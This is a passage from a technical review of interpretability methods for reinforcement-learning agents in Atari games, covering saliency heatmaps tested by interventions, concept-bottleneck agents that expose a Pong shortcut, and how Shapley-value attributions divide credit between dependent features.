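In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to walk along every passage of a board while avoiding enemies. The heatmaps often marked the displayed score as strongly as the player, which surprised Atrey and colleagues. They considered that the agent might have learned that a rising score goes with reward, or that it might use the score to look up its next move, since the game is deterministic and a given route always produces the same score at the same point.

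They then falsified the score in four ways and played 50 games with each, recording the first 1,000 steps. For each manipulation, they measured how much the reward and the heatmap's intensity on the score differed from those in a normal game, and how strongly the two differences correlated.

| Displayed score | Correlation, object heatmaps | Correlation, blur heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 |
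| Random number from 1 to 200, new every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 every step | 0.119 | −0.09 |

The reward changed under all four manipulations, usually because the agent died early, but the heat on the score stayed close to what it was in a normal game. Even at the largest correlation, 0.274, changes in heat account for less than 8% of the variation in changes in reward. According to the p-values in the appendix, all the correlations for object heatmaps are statistically significant except the correlation of 0.041, although the main text calls all but one insignificant. Part of the correlation may come from how Atrey and colleagues treated early deaths, since they set the heat to zero for the rest of the game and kept the last reward.

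The heatmaps correctly highlighted the score, because changing it affected how well the agent played. But they did not show which changes would harm its play or what the agent used the score for.

### Enemies that come closer

Enemies in Amidar seemed to become hotter on the heatmap when they were close to the player, which would suggest that the agent had learned to spot and avoid nearby enemies. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames and compared each enemy's heat with its distance from the player. Then they moved enemies closer or further away by hand and measured the heat again.

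The object heatmaps showed no general pattern linking an enemy's heat to its distance, even before Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies. Only one of the five enemies was clearly hotter when near, with a correlation of −0.275 between heat and distance, and another was slightly cooler when near (0.119). The table also lists −0.298 for a third enemy, but this is probably a misprint for −0.030, which fits the p-value beside it. When the enemies were moved, no correlation was larger than 0.063 in either direction.

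The blur heatmaps gave a different result, which the main text does not discuss. In normal play, all five enemies were hotter when near, with correlations from −0.191 to −0.320. After the intervention, only the enemy with the most data still had a correlation distinguishable from zero, at −0.126. The pattern in these heatmaps was therefore real, but for most enemies distance did not appear to cause it.

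This test is less clean than the Breakout test because moving an enemy changes both its distance from the player and its position on the board. That makes the intervention close to a fat-hand one by Atrey and colleagues' own definitions.

### Failures of naming and failures of correlation

Some of these mistakes come from the features people chose. A heatmap highlights parts of the screen, and the viewer has to decide which feature they represent. The same highlighted pixels in Breakout could represent a tunnel, missing bricks or just that part of the screen. Distance is even harder to show because it is a relation between two objects, and no pixel contains it. If an agent responded to the distance between the player and the enemy, the heatmap might highlight both, but it would look the same if the agent responded to each of them separately.

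People understand what the score is, but its correlation with other features caused trouble. The score rises with time, so in ordinary play it indicates how long the game has lasted, how far the agent has got along its route and how many passages remain. The agent may be using the score as a clock, like the agents mentioned by Suau and colleagues that relied on timers. The score also helps to predict the return, so it would be hot in a heatmap of the value even if it had no effect on the action. Huber and colleagues noticed that four of their five methods regularly highlighted the score. The fifth, which measures only what is specific to the chosen action, did not highlight it in any of the heatmaps they looked at.

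In Breakout, both problems occurred together. The name "tunnel" was a guess. If the agent had dug tunnels all over the wall, anyone could have refuted that guess by watching it play. But when a tunnel is always in the same place, only an intervention can show whether the place or the tunnel matters.

### Heatmaps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues regard heatmaps as an exploratory tool that can suggest what to test but cannot replace the test. In Seaquest, for example, images of an empty oxygen meter gave researchers a reason to look at how the agent died.

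Greydanus and colleagues had already shown that a heatmap can reveal when an agent relies on hints instead of the game itself. They trained agents to copy an expert agent and added a few pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most probable action. Other agents received random values in those pixels and had to learn from the game. Nobody could distinguish the two kinds of agent by how they played, but the heatmaps showed which ones relied on the hints. The hint and the ball's position are dependent features because both carry information about the right move. The heatmap could separate them because they occupy different pixels, so the hint can be blurred without changing the ball.

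The heatmaps also helped 31 students who watched an agent of each kind play Breakout. Without heatmaps, 48% thought the cheating agent had the more robust strategy and 36% chose the other agent. With heatmaps, 26% chose the cheating agent and 58% chose the other. However, the researchers had planted the hint themselves, so its meaning was clear, whereas the meaning of a tunnel or a score is far more open to interpretation.

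### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Beylier, Selder and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct recent test, combining heatmaps with changes to the game. It adds up the heat for each object, such as the ball or the bricks, over 50 images, and compares agents trained with four methods, ten agents per method. In Breakout, agents trained with DQN, or with a variant called QR-DQN, ended up with about 60% of the heat on the bricks, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. All agents received the same images, so the size and colour of the bricks cannot explain the difference.

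Beylier and colleagues then changed the colour of the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all of their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Changing the colour of the score and the wall, which were not hot, had no measurable effect on any agent. So the heatmaps predicted which agents would fail, and three other ways of computing heatmaps also showed the DQN and QR-DQN agents relying on the bricks. But this prediction is much more modest than the one about tunnels, because it covers only whether the network depends on the bricks' pixels, not what it uses them for.

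In another of their experiments, on dependent features, a simulated arm had to press one of four buttons, and its network received both a camera image and the arm's joint angles. If the buttons never move, the joint angles are enough to find them. Agents trained with buttons that moved by 10 centimetres had significantly more heat on the buttons in the image than agents trained with fixed buttons. Beylier and colleagues take this as a sign that the fixed-button agents relied too much on the joint angles. They report only this comparison, though moving the buttons for the fixed-button agents would have been a more direct test. They also warn that adding up heat by object can obscure relations such as distances and speeds.

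*Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in robots that learn by imitation, the share of a heatmap's hottest regions that lies on irrelevant background predicts how well a policy handles new situations.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody knows how a trained network chooses its actions, so a heatmap can't be checked against a known answer. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) therefore rebuilt the Atari console in a form that allows gradients, because every step of how it works is known. In Space Invaders, the joystick moves the player's cannon, yet the plain gradient from the joystick to the screen was zero everywhere. The console stores the cannon's position as a whole number of columns, and a tiny change in the input doesn't move it to the next column. After Maier and colleagues smoothed this step, the gradient was nonzero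 only at the cannon. They have not yet tested heatmaps of trained agents, and this failure may not occur there, since networks don't usually contain such steps.

Changing the game state no longer requires a reimplementation like Toybox. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) overwrite the console's memory while the original game runs, and offer more than 224 variations of more than 33 games. Many are easier than the original. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a road, and one variation stops all the cars. Across 17 games, every type of agent they tested scored lower on the variations than on the originals. A lower score alone doesn't identify the feature an agent relied on, but a variation that changes only one thing narrows the possibilities. Blüml and colleagues consider such changes necessary because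 heatmaps show which zones are decisive without explaining the reasoning. Their main example is Pong, where the heatmap highlights the ball and both paddles.

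## The ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players each move a paddle up and down to hit a ball past the other, and the first to score 21 points wins. Researchers report the result as the difference in points, from −21 to 21. Trained agents usually beat the game's built-in opponent easily. But many of them place their paddle by the height of the opponent's paddle rather than by the ball, even though heatmaps of their networks highlight the ball and both paddles. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues discovered this in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), using agents that can only use human-interpretable features.

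### From the screen to a decision tree

A concept bottleneck is a stage in a model that contains only quantities people understand, called concepts. All information must pass through it. In image classification, a function g turns the picture x into a list of concepts, such as the objects' colours, written c = g(x). A second function f predicts the label from that list alone, y = f(c). A person can read the list and can delete a concept to stop the model from using it.

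Properties of single objects are not enough for most games, because a player has to know where objects are relative to each other. Delfosse and colleagues therefore put two bottlenecks in a row and call the result a Successive Concept Bottleneck agent, or SCoBot:

$$s_t \xrightarrow{\;\omega\;} \Omega_t \xrightarrow{\;\mu\;} \Gamma_t \xrightarrow{\;\rho\;} a_t$$

Here s_t stands for the most recent frames of the game. The object extractor ω turns them into a list of objects Ω_t, each with a class (such as ball or enemy paddle), current and previous position, size, colour and orientation. The relation extractor μ applies a fixed list of functions to these objects to produce the relations Γ_t, and can also pass on properties unchanged. The action selector ρ then chooses the action a_t.

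The researchers wrote the functions by hand. Training does not add to the list or change it, though a user can. A user can also prune it, which means deleting concepts before training. It is possible to delete whole objects, single properties or functions, the use of a function on a particular pair of objects, and actions that do nothing useful. In the experiments, the researchers did the pruning themselves and dropped whatever they considered unimportant for each game. For Pong, they kept two of the eight functions:

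| Function | What it computes | Kept for Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along an axis | Horizontal and vertical distance between two objects | Yes |
| Velocity | Speed and direction of an object's movement | Yes |
| Euclidean distance | Straight-line distance between two objects | No |
| Speed | Pixels an object moves per step | No |
| Trajectory | The point on one object's path that is closest to another object | No |
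| Centre | The midpoint between two objects | No |
| Colour | The name of an object's colour, such as red | No |
| Nearest objects | Hides all but the few objects closest to the player | No |

The action selector starts as a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. The researchers train it with PPO, then use VIPER to turn it into a decision tree. The tree replaces the network and plays the game itself, so anyone who reads it is reading the actual policy rather than a surrogate.

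Trees depend more than networks on relations such as the vertical distance between the ball and the paddle. Each split in a tree compares one number with a cut-off, so a tree that has this distance can test whether the ball is higher with one split. With only the two heights, it needs a different cut-off for the ball at every height of the paddle. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the trees played worse in six of nine games, but the networks did noticeably worse in only one, because a network can compute a distance from two positions.

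### A tree that barely used the ball

The experiments covered nine Atari games, with 20 million frames of training per agent and three training runs per game. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary deep agents that receive the last four frames in black and white. SCoBots received the objects' positions from OCAtari, a program that reads them from the console's memory, so they did not have to find the objects on the screen. In Pong, SCoBots without pruning scored 17.2 on average and the deep agents scored 16.4. A human reference player scored 14.6, and random play scored −20.7.

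The researchers then followed the path through the unpruned agent's tree for one moment of a Pong game. The action depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball.

Such an agent can win because of how the opponent moves. Blüml and colleagues describe the opponent as moving down if the ball is below its paddle and up if the ball is above, so its height follows the ball's with a short delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded both heights every ten frames. The Pearson correlation between the heights was 0.996, and two rank correlations were 0.995 and 0.964.

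If the ball's height is spread evenly over the 156 pixels that the agent's paddle can cover, its standard deviation is about 45 pixels. With a correlation of 0.996, predicting the ball's height from the opponent's leaves a typical error of √(1 − 0.996²) × 45, or roughly 4 pixels. The agent's paddle is 16 pixels tall, so an agent that relies on the opponent's height will usually still hit the ball.

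The opponent follows the ball whatever the agent does, so this dependence does not come from the agent's policy, unlike the one in the maze with the coloured signals. The correlation should therefore also hold for trained agents, though it may be a little weaker because they play steep shots that the opponent fails to reach.

The agent can put its paddle in about the right place using the position of either the ball or the opponent's paddle, so the reward barely favors learning one over the other. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable feature because the ball flickers on the screen. This could be true of agents that receive the screen as input, but it is less convincing for SCoBots, whose object positions came from the game's memory.

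The tree also provides no evidence about the deep agents, which learned from pixels. Their heatmaps are equally consistent with an agent that follows the ball and uses the opponent's position to aim past the opponent, and with one that uses the opponent's position to locate the ball.

### An invisible opponent and a lazy one

To find out which explanation was right, Delfosse and colleagues took agents trained on the normal game and tested them, without further training, in two modified versions of Pong. In one version, the opponent is invisible but still plays. In the other, which they call LazyEnemy, the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back.

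The source code of the Atari games is not public, so both versions work by changing the console's memory. *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced this set of modified games, identifies two memory cells that hold the height of the opponent's paddle. For the lazy opponent, the program also monitors the ball's horizontal speed. While the ball is flying towards the agent, the program keeps overwriting the opponent's height with the previous value.

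With the opponent invisible, both SCoBots and deep agents fell to the level of random play. They may have needed the opponent to find the ball, or they may have failed because the altered screen was unlike anything in training. A network's output on such a screen may be meaningless, whatever it used the opponent for. Heatmaps made by painting over objects have the same problem. SCoBots are equally vulnerable because if the program enters zeros for a missing object, for example, the tree will treat the opponent as if it were at the edge of the screen.

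The lazy opponent is a better test. Both paddles and the ball stay visible, and each is in a position that also occurs in normal games. The change breaks the link between the opponent and the ball just when the agent has to get to the ball. An agent that tracks the ball itself should hardly notice. Blüml and colleagues later ran this test on six types of deep agent, all trained on the normal game for 200 million frames:

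| Player | Normal Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| M-DQN (a variant of DQN) | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN (a variant of DQN) | 19 | −18 |
| C51 (learns the whole distribution of returns) | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA (learns from many games in parallel) | 9 | 6 |
| People after 10 to 15 minutes of practice | −15.2 | −12.2 |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 |

Five of the six fell from winning to losing heavily. The modified game does not seem harder. People scored slightly better on it, although the difference is within the margin of error and everybody played the modified version last, after more practice. Earlier work also showed that deep agents play the modified versions as well as the original if they train on them, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025).

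The agents still played better than random. A score of −15 means losing by about 21 to 6, which is what beginners manage in the normal game. One likely reason is that the lazy opponent stops at the height where it hit the ball, so its position still roughly predicts where a fairly flat shot will arrive.

IMPALA shows that agents do not have to learn the shortcut, since its drop from 9 to 6 is within the margin of error. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its general resilience likely comes from how it collects experience and corrects for old data, but they did not test this.

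The lazy-opponent test also leaves some doubt, because a motionless opponent combined with an approaching ball is new to the agent. No test can avoid this problem entirely when two features always occur together, as with the red light and the stopped car. Recording where the agent moves its paddle would be more informative than the score alone. If the paddle lines up with the motionless opponent while the ball flies past, the agent is certainly using the shortcut. If the paddle moves erratically, the network may simply be failing on an unfamiliar input.

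### A lower score can have other causes

An agent's score can drop in a modified game for reasons other than a false cue. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her captive joey while monkeys attack her. One modification removes the monkeys and the coconuts they throw, so she can reach the joey safely. Blüml and colleagues found that with this change, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0, while people's scores rose from 460 to 2,431.

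Delfosse and colleagues had already seen why. Agents learn to punch monkeys on the bottom floor because this earns more points than climbing, and without monkeys there is nothing to punch. The agent had learned to maximise a reward that didn't match the story of the game, and it need not have mistaken one feature for another. In Pong, the reward was fine but the agent relied on the wrong feature. The two failures look the same in a table of scores, so researchers had to examine the agent's behaviour or its tree to tell them apart.

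Changing the memory also limits the possible tests, because a program can only change what the console stores there, and in practice it mostly switches things off. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, therefore rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch. In the rewritten Kangaroo, users can move the ladders, whose positions are not in the original console's memory. Users can also change the rules or the reward of a game with a few lines of code. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rewritten games again mostly scored lower when something in the game changed.

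On one graphics processor, an agent can train on 100 million steps of the rewritten games in under an hour from pixels, or in under 17 minutes from lists of objects. This makes it practical to train an agent, find a shortcut, change the features and train again within a day. But the rewritten games are not exact copies, so an agent trained on the original console games can't be tested in them directly.

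### Taking the opponent out

After finding the shortcut in the tree, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new SCoBots. These scored 17.5 in normal Pong, compared with 17.2 before, and could also play against the invisible opponent.

The pruned agent never receives the opponent's position, so hiding the opponent doesn't change the agent's input, and its success in that test is not very informative. Its score in the normal game is more informative, because it shows that the agent can find the ball by itself and win without knowing where the opponent is. According to the researchers, it wins by playing steep shots that the opponent can't reach.

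But a good human player looks at the opponent's position to decide where to aim, and pruning rules this out along with the shortcut. The agent loses nothing against the built-in opponent, which just follows the ball, but it might against one that anticipates shots. Delfosse and colleagues also describe a narrower form of pruning, which only stops the program from computing the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent can then still use the opponent's position to aim, but it could also rebuild the shortcut from the two paddles' heights.

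The researchers also tried giving the agent an extra reward for keeping its paddle level with the ball, without removing any features. They did this mainly because points are rare at first. An agent that moves at random needs about 2,230 steps to win a point, and the extra reward cut this to about 820 for an agent at the start of training. They observed that agents trained this way did not rely on the opponent, since the extra reward makes the ball the better feature to learn. However, whoever designs the reward still has to know that the ball is the right feature.

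Pruning had mixed effects in the other games. In Seaquest, the score more than doubled, from 1,055 to 2,411, after the researchers removed every relation and colour. In Boxing, it fell from 97.1 to 69.0, well below the deep agents' 90.3, after they removed features including previous positions, speed and velocity, which left the agent with no information about movement. The main text lists Boxing as a game in which SCoBots beat deep agents, but according to the appendix, they did so only without pruning.

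Removing the wrong feature might not lower the score either. The unpruned agent made little use of the ball and still scored 17.2, so an agent trained without the ball instead of the opponent might do nearly as well in the normal game. Its explanations would be readable, and only a test like the lazy opponent would reveal the mistake.

### The shortcut depends on the form of the input

The 2025 study of object-centric attention suggests that an agent can still learn shortcuts when people can read its features. Blüml and colleagues trained PPO agents on normal Pong with six kinds of input. Four are masks, which blank out the background and keep different amounts of each object's appearance. Another is a list of the objects' positions and other properties, much like the first bottleneck of a SCoBot. All six agents reached a perfect score of 21 in the normal game.

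| Input | Lazy opponent | Invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Plain screen | −4.4 | Not reported |
| Objects as they look, background blank | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| White boxes in place of the objects | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Boxes with one shade per class of object | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| A separate picture for each class of object | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| List of positions and properties | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The agents given a list, the easiest input for people to read, lost every point against the lazy opponent. The agents given masks could also use the opponent's paddle, which was in their picture, but they relied on it much less. They played perfectly even when the opponent was invisible, so a missing paddle need not ruin an agent's play. This partly answers the worry about unfamiliar input, but a missing entry may do more damage to agents that work from a list.

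Blüml and colleagues credit the combination of the masks and the type of network. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels first, and when the ball bounces off the agent's paddle, it is closer to that paddle than the opponent's paddle is. The agent with the plain screen also used a convolutional network and still lost, so the type of network alone can't be the reason. The results also vary a lot between games. With white boxes, the 95% confidence interval for the lazy opponent runs from −2 to 20.

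The researchers conclude that an agent can avoid the Pong shortcut without symbolic features, meaning named objects with listed properties, and their results support this. But masks don't show what the agent responds to. The researchers had to modify the game to learn that the agent with masks was using the ball. With SCoBots, the tree showed which features to check before anyone had thought of a test.

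Across 15 games, readable features helped somewhat. In their study with human players, Blüml and colleagues found that colour changes hardly affected object-based agents. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop of all the agents, 20%, and lost less than 30% of their score in nine of the 15 games. Most gameplay changes still caused large drops in the object-based agents' scores.

### Perfect objects and a fixed list of relations

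All the SCoBot results depend on OCAtari, which finds objects almost without error because it reads the game's memory. Outside old video games, a program has no such memory to read and must detect objects in images. To simulate this, Delfosse and colleagues made the extractor miss objects 5% of the time and shifted the objects' positions at random, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels in each direction. Agents trained on this noisy input did about as well as agents trained without the noise in every game except Kangaroo. However, these agents chose actions with neural networks, and a decision tree with sharp cut-offs may react worse to a shift of three pixels.

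Real detectors could also make shortcuts more likely. The ball in Pong is small and fast, so a detector would probably lose it more often than a paddle. The opponent's paddle would then be the more reliable guide to the ball's height, and an agent would be more likely to learn to rely on it. As described, the noise test did not give the ball a higher error rate than the paddles, so it would not reveal this effect.

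The list of functions also limits what an explanation can include. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, and the walls are not objects with a position and a speed. A dot may be ten pixels away but on the other side of a wall, and none of the eight functions computes the length of the path to it. Delfosse and colleagues mention this gap and suggest adding path-finding methods. Without them, an explanation of a SCoBot can't include the route, even if a good player would think about the route first.

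Newer work builds a relation into the input from the start. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, give every object's position relative to one chosen object, the anchor. If p_i is the position of object i and p_ψ that of the anchor, the agent receives

$$\Delta p_i = p_i - p_\psi,$$

and likewise for velocities. In most Atari games the anchor is the player's own figure, so the agent can learn "the car is just to my right" once instead of separately for every place on the screen.

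They tested this on 13 Atari games, scoring random play as 0 and a human reference player as 1. With relative positions, a transformer network's typical score rose from 0.54 to 1.10, and a simpler network's rose from 0.62 to 0.77. An agent that received pixels scored 0.69. In modified games, the transformer lost 4% of its score with relative positions and 30% with absolute ones. The method still reads object positions from the console's memory, and a person has to choose the anchor. In a separate game of tag, Derstroff and colleagues found that the gains depend on choosing an object that matters to the decision.

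Relative positions don't remove the dependence in Pong, however. They are measured from the agent's own paddle, so the agent receives the ball's height and the opponent's height, each minus its own paddle's height. Subtracting the same number from both leaves the gap between the ball and the opponent unchanged, and as long as the opponent follows the ball, either result is enough to work out where the ball is. The second result, the vertical distance between the two paddles, is also the feature that the unpruned SCoBot's tree used.

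## A road sign with two matching readings: dividing credit between dependent features

In Pong, an agent can place its paddle by following the ball or the opponent, and an attribution has to divide the credit between the two. Researchers disagree about how to divide it when two features carry the same information. Beechey and colleagues' example of a car that follows road signs is small enough to work out by hand.

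Each sign shows an arrow and the number of miles to the destination, so a state consists of a direction and a distance. On every trip, the car first reaches the sign (right, 10) and turns right, then reaches (left, 2), turns left and arrives, so it makes half of its decisions in each state. Direction and distance are completely dependent, since a right arrow always comes with 10 miles and a left arrow with 2. The car never reaches a sign that reads (right, 2) or (left, 10).

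### Filling in the missing half of a sign

Computing Shapley values requires the probability that the car turns right when the policy has only the arrow, only the distance, or neither, but the policy accepts only complete signs. Beechey and colleagues keep the policy as it is and average its outputs over possible values of the missing features. They object that a new agent trained on half a sign would solve a different problem and might not act like the original. A special symbol could replace the missing half, but the policy was never trained on one.

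Let p^π(s) be the share of its decisions that a car with policy π makes in state s. Let C be the set of known features and s_C their values in the current state s. Conditional filling-in gives action a the probability

$$v_{\text{cond}}(C)=\sum_{s'}p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a),$$

which is the policy's average output over the visited states s′ that agree with s on the known features. Marginal filling-in gives it the probability

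$$v_{\text{marg}}(C)=\sum_{s'}p^{\pi}(s')\,\pi\bigl((s_C,s'_{\bar C}),a\bigr),$$

where the combined state takes its known features from s and all others from s′. Here s′ can be any visited state, so the combination may be one that never occurs.

Suppose the policy uses only the arrow. For the right turn at the first sign, the two formulas give these probabilities:

| Known features | Conditional | Marginal |
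|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| Direction (right) | 1 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 |
| Distance (10 miles) | 1 | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when the distance alone is known. The only visited state with 10 miles has a right arrow, so conditional filling-in always gives a right turn. Marginal filling-in also combines 10 miles with the left arrow from the other sign, and the policy turns left at (left, 10).

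Averaging over the two orders in which the features can become known gives, with conditional filling-in,

$$\phi_{\text{dir}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-\tfrac12)+(1-1)\bigr]=0.25,\qquad \phi_{\text{dist}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-\tfrac12)+(1-1)\bigr]=0.25,$$

and with marginal filling-in,

$$\phi_{\text{dir}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(1-\tfrac12)+(1-\tfrac12)\bigr]=0.5,\qquad \phi_{\text{dist}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(\tfrac12-\tfrac12)+(1-1)\bigr]=0.$$

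Both pairs add up to 0.5, because the probability rises from 0.5 to 1. The left turn at the second sign gives the same numbers.

When the arrow is covered, conditional filling-in uses knowledge of the route to work it out from the distance, while marginal filling-in fills it in without using the distance. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional method. They prove that, of all policies that use only the known features, the one it produces has the lowest average squared error relative to the original policy's action probabilities.

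### A different policy with the same trips

A car that ignores the arrow and turns right at 10 miles and left at 2 makes exactly the same trips. Conditional filling-in must again give 0.25 to each feature, because its formula contains only the policy's outputs in visited states, where the two policies agree. Marginal filling-in gives 0 to direction and 0.5 to distance.

Marginal filling-in separates the two policies by using their outputs in states that never occur. Let a be the probability that a policy turns right at (right, 2), and b the probability that it turns right at (left, 10). For any policy that makes the usual trips, the marginal credits for the right turn at the first sign are

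$$\phi_{\text{dir}}=\frac{1+a-b}{4},\qquad \phi_{\text{dist}}=\frac{1-a+b}{4}.$$

If a and b are each 0 or 1, four policies are possible, just as four rules fitted the record of the car that always stopped behind another driver at red lights:

| The car turns right if | At (right, 2) | At (left, 10) | Marginal credit for direction | Marginal credit for distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the arrow points right | right | left | 0.5 | 0 |
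| the distance is 10 | left | right | 0 | 0.5 |
| both are true | left | left | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| at least one is true | right | right | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last two policies get the same credits even though they differ on both missing signs. The credits depend only on the difference between a and b, so even in this small example they don't reveal the individual values.

An engineer who wants to know which policy the car follows can put up a sign with a right arrow and 2 miles. A car that goes by the arrow will turn right, and one that goes by the distance will turn left. A second test, with a left arrow and 10 miles, is enough to tell all four policies apart. As in the maze, records of ordinary trips can't distinguish them.

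Conditional filling-in can divide the credit equally even when the recorded decisions show which feature the policy uses. Suppose the route changes and the car now makes 40% of its decisions at (right, 10), 40% at (left, 2) and 20% at (right, 2). A car that uses only the arrow turns right at the new sign, (right, 2). It clearly doesn't go by the distance, because it turns left at one sign with 2 miles and right at another. Yet at (right, 10), each feature still gets a credit of 0.2. The probability of a right turn is 0.6 when neither feature is known and 1 when either is known, since 10 miles still occurs only with a right arrow. Conditional credit therefore measures how much a feature helps to predict the action, which can be a lot even if the policy never uses that feature.

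### The same sign and the length of the trip

In SVERL, the framework of Beechey and colleagues, the same calculation also works for the return and for a prediction of the return. Suppose the car receives −1 for each turn and +10 on arrival. Its return is then 8 from the first sign and 9 from the second. If it turns right at the second sign, it leaves the map and the trip ends with −1.

Hiding a feature can change the return only by changing what the car does. Beechey and colleagues therefore assume the car lacks the feature only in the state under study and has full information everywhere else. They then compute the return it would earn on average.

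At the first sign, where both roads are equally long, the return is 8 whichever features are available to the car, so both features receive zero credit. At the second sign, a car with neither feature turns left half the time, for an expected return of ½ × 9 + ½ × (−1) = 4. With conditional filling-in, either feature alone raises this to 9, so direction and distance split the gain of 5 equally and receive 2.5 each. With marginal filling-in and a policy that uses only the arrow, direction receives all 5.

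A correct piece of information can receive negative credit. In a small grid world that Beechey and colleagues describe, the best action is east in square 1 and north in the other three squares where the agent makes decisions. In square 2, an agent that knows nothing about its position goes north with probability 6/7. If it learns only its row, it can't tell square 2 from square 1, and the probability falls to 2/3. Its expected return falls from 6.83 to 6.5, compared with 7 when it knows both its row and column. The row receives a credit of about −0.17 and the column 0.33. A negative credit therefore doesn't mean that an agent with all the other features would do better without this one.

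Predictions work differently because the car's behaviour stays fixed and only the forecast changes. Without any knowledge of the current sign, the forecast is the average return, 8.5. Knowing either half of the first sign lowers it to 8, and knowing either half of the second raises it to 9. Conditional filling-in therefore gives each feature −0.25 at the first sign and 0.25 at the second. The arrow gets credit because a right arrow appears only when the car is still far away.

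The forecast need not use the same feature as the policy. If the policy uses only the arrow and the forecast only the distance, the credits are as follows, with direction first in each pair:

| Target and method | First sign (right, 10) | Second sign (left, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Action, conditional | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Action, marginal | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Return, conditional | 0 and 0 | 2.5 and 2.5 |
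| Return, marginal | 0 and 0 | 5 and 0 |
| Prediction, conditional | −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Prediction, marginal | 0 and −0.5 | 0 and 0.5 |

A reader who took the marginal credits for the prediction as reasons for the action would wrongly conclude that the car acts on the distance. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* gives a similar case in another grid, where the best action is north in every square. Knowing a coordinate never changes what the agent does or earns, yet in the bottom row the vertical coordinate gets a credit of −0.5 for the prediction, because the agent is further from the goal there.

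### Why a feature's credit averages to zero

Averaging the arrow's credit over all visited states does not show how important the arrow is in general. For the action "turn right", the conditional credit is 0.25 at the first sign and −0.25 at the second, where the arrow makes a right turn less likely, so the average is zero. Beechey and colleagues prove that the average is zero for every feature, action and policy if states are weighted by how often the agent visits them.

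A feature's credit combines the changes in v(C) when that feature is added to C. With conditional filling-in, v(C) is the average output among the visited states that match the explained state on the features in C. Averaging v(C) over all visited states gives the overall probability of the action, whichever features C contains. Adding a feature therefore changes v(C) by zero on average, so the feature's credit also averages to zero.

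Beechey and colleagues say that this follows from efficiency, but efficiency alone shows only that the sum of all features' credits averages to zero. Their proof instead uses the argument about group averages and covers conditional filling-in. The result also holds for marginal filling-in because, on average over visited states, it makes no difference whether we keep the features in C and draw the rest, or keep the rest and draw the features in C. The effect of adding a feature to C therefore cancels the effect of adding it to the other features outside C, since the Shapley formula weights both equally.

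A long-run average credit of zero is therefore no evidence that a feature is unimportant. In the road-sign example, averaging the credit for whichever turn the car takes gives 0.25. Credits for the return need not average to zero either, because the return when no features are known is not an average over visited states. With conditional filling-in, each feature's average credit for the return is 1.25. Beechey and colleagues leave open how useful such averages are.

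### Should an unused feature receive zero?

Much of the argument began with SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee, who introduced it in 2017, defined the values with conditional filling-in but computed them with marginal filling-in, as an approximation that assumes independent features. Others then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that the marginal version was already correct and did not need improving.

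One argument for marginal filling-in starts from the difference between an object's features in the world and the numbers a program receives. Direction and distance may depend on each other in the world, but an engineer can enter any pair of values into the program and change one without changing the other. An attribution is supposed to show which inputs caused the output, so it should use such interventions. Marginal filling-in does this by setting the known inputs directly and drawing the others from their usual distribution.

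Janzing and colleagues give a counterexample to the conditional method. Their function has two inputs that are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. It returns the first input and doesn't use the second. When both are 1, conditional filling-in gives the second input a credit of 0.25, by the same arithmetic as for the road sign.

Janzing and colleagues explain why this does not violate nullity, the axiom that a player who adds nothing receives nothing. The axiom applies to the characteristic function v, and under conditional filling-in the second input raises v when it becomes known first. Shapley's proof takes v as given, so it can't settle this dispute about v.

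Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, also found the problem in practice. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients to predict the progress of the disease. The model used only three of the ten features, but conditional filling-in gave credit to the other seven too. They point out that in a fairness check, this could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that a model uses a feature it must not use.

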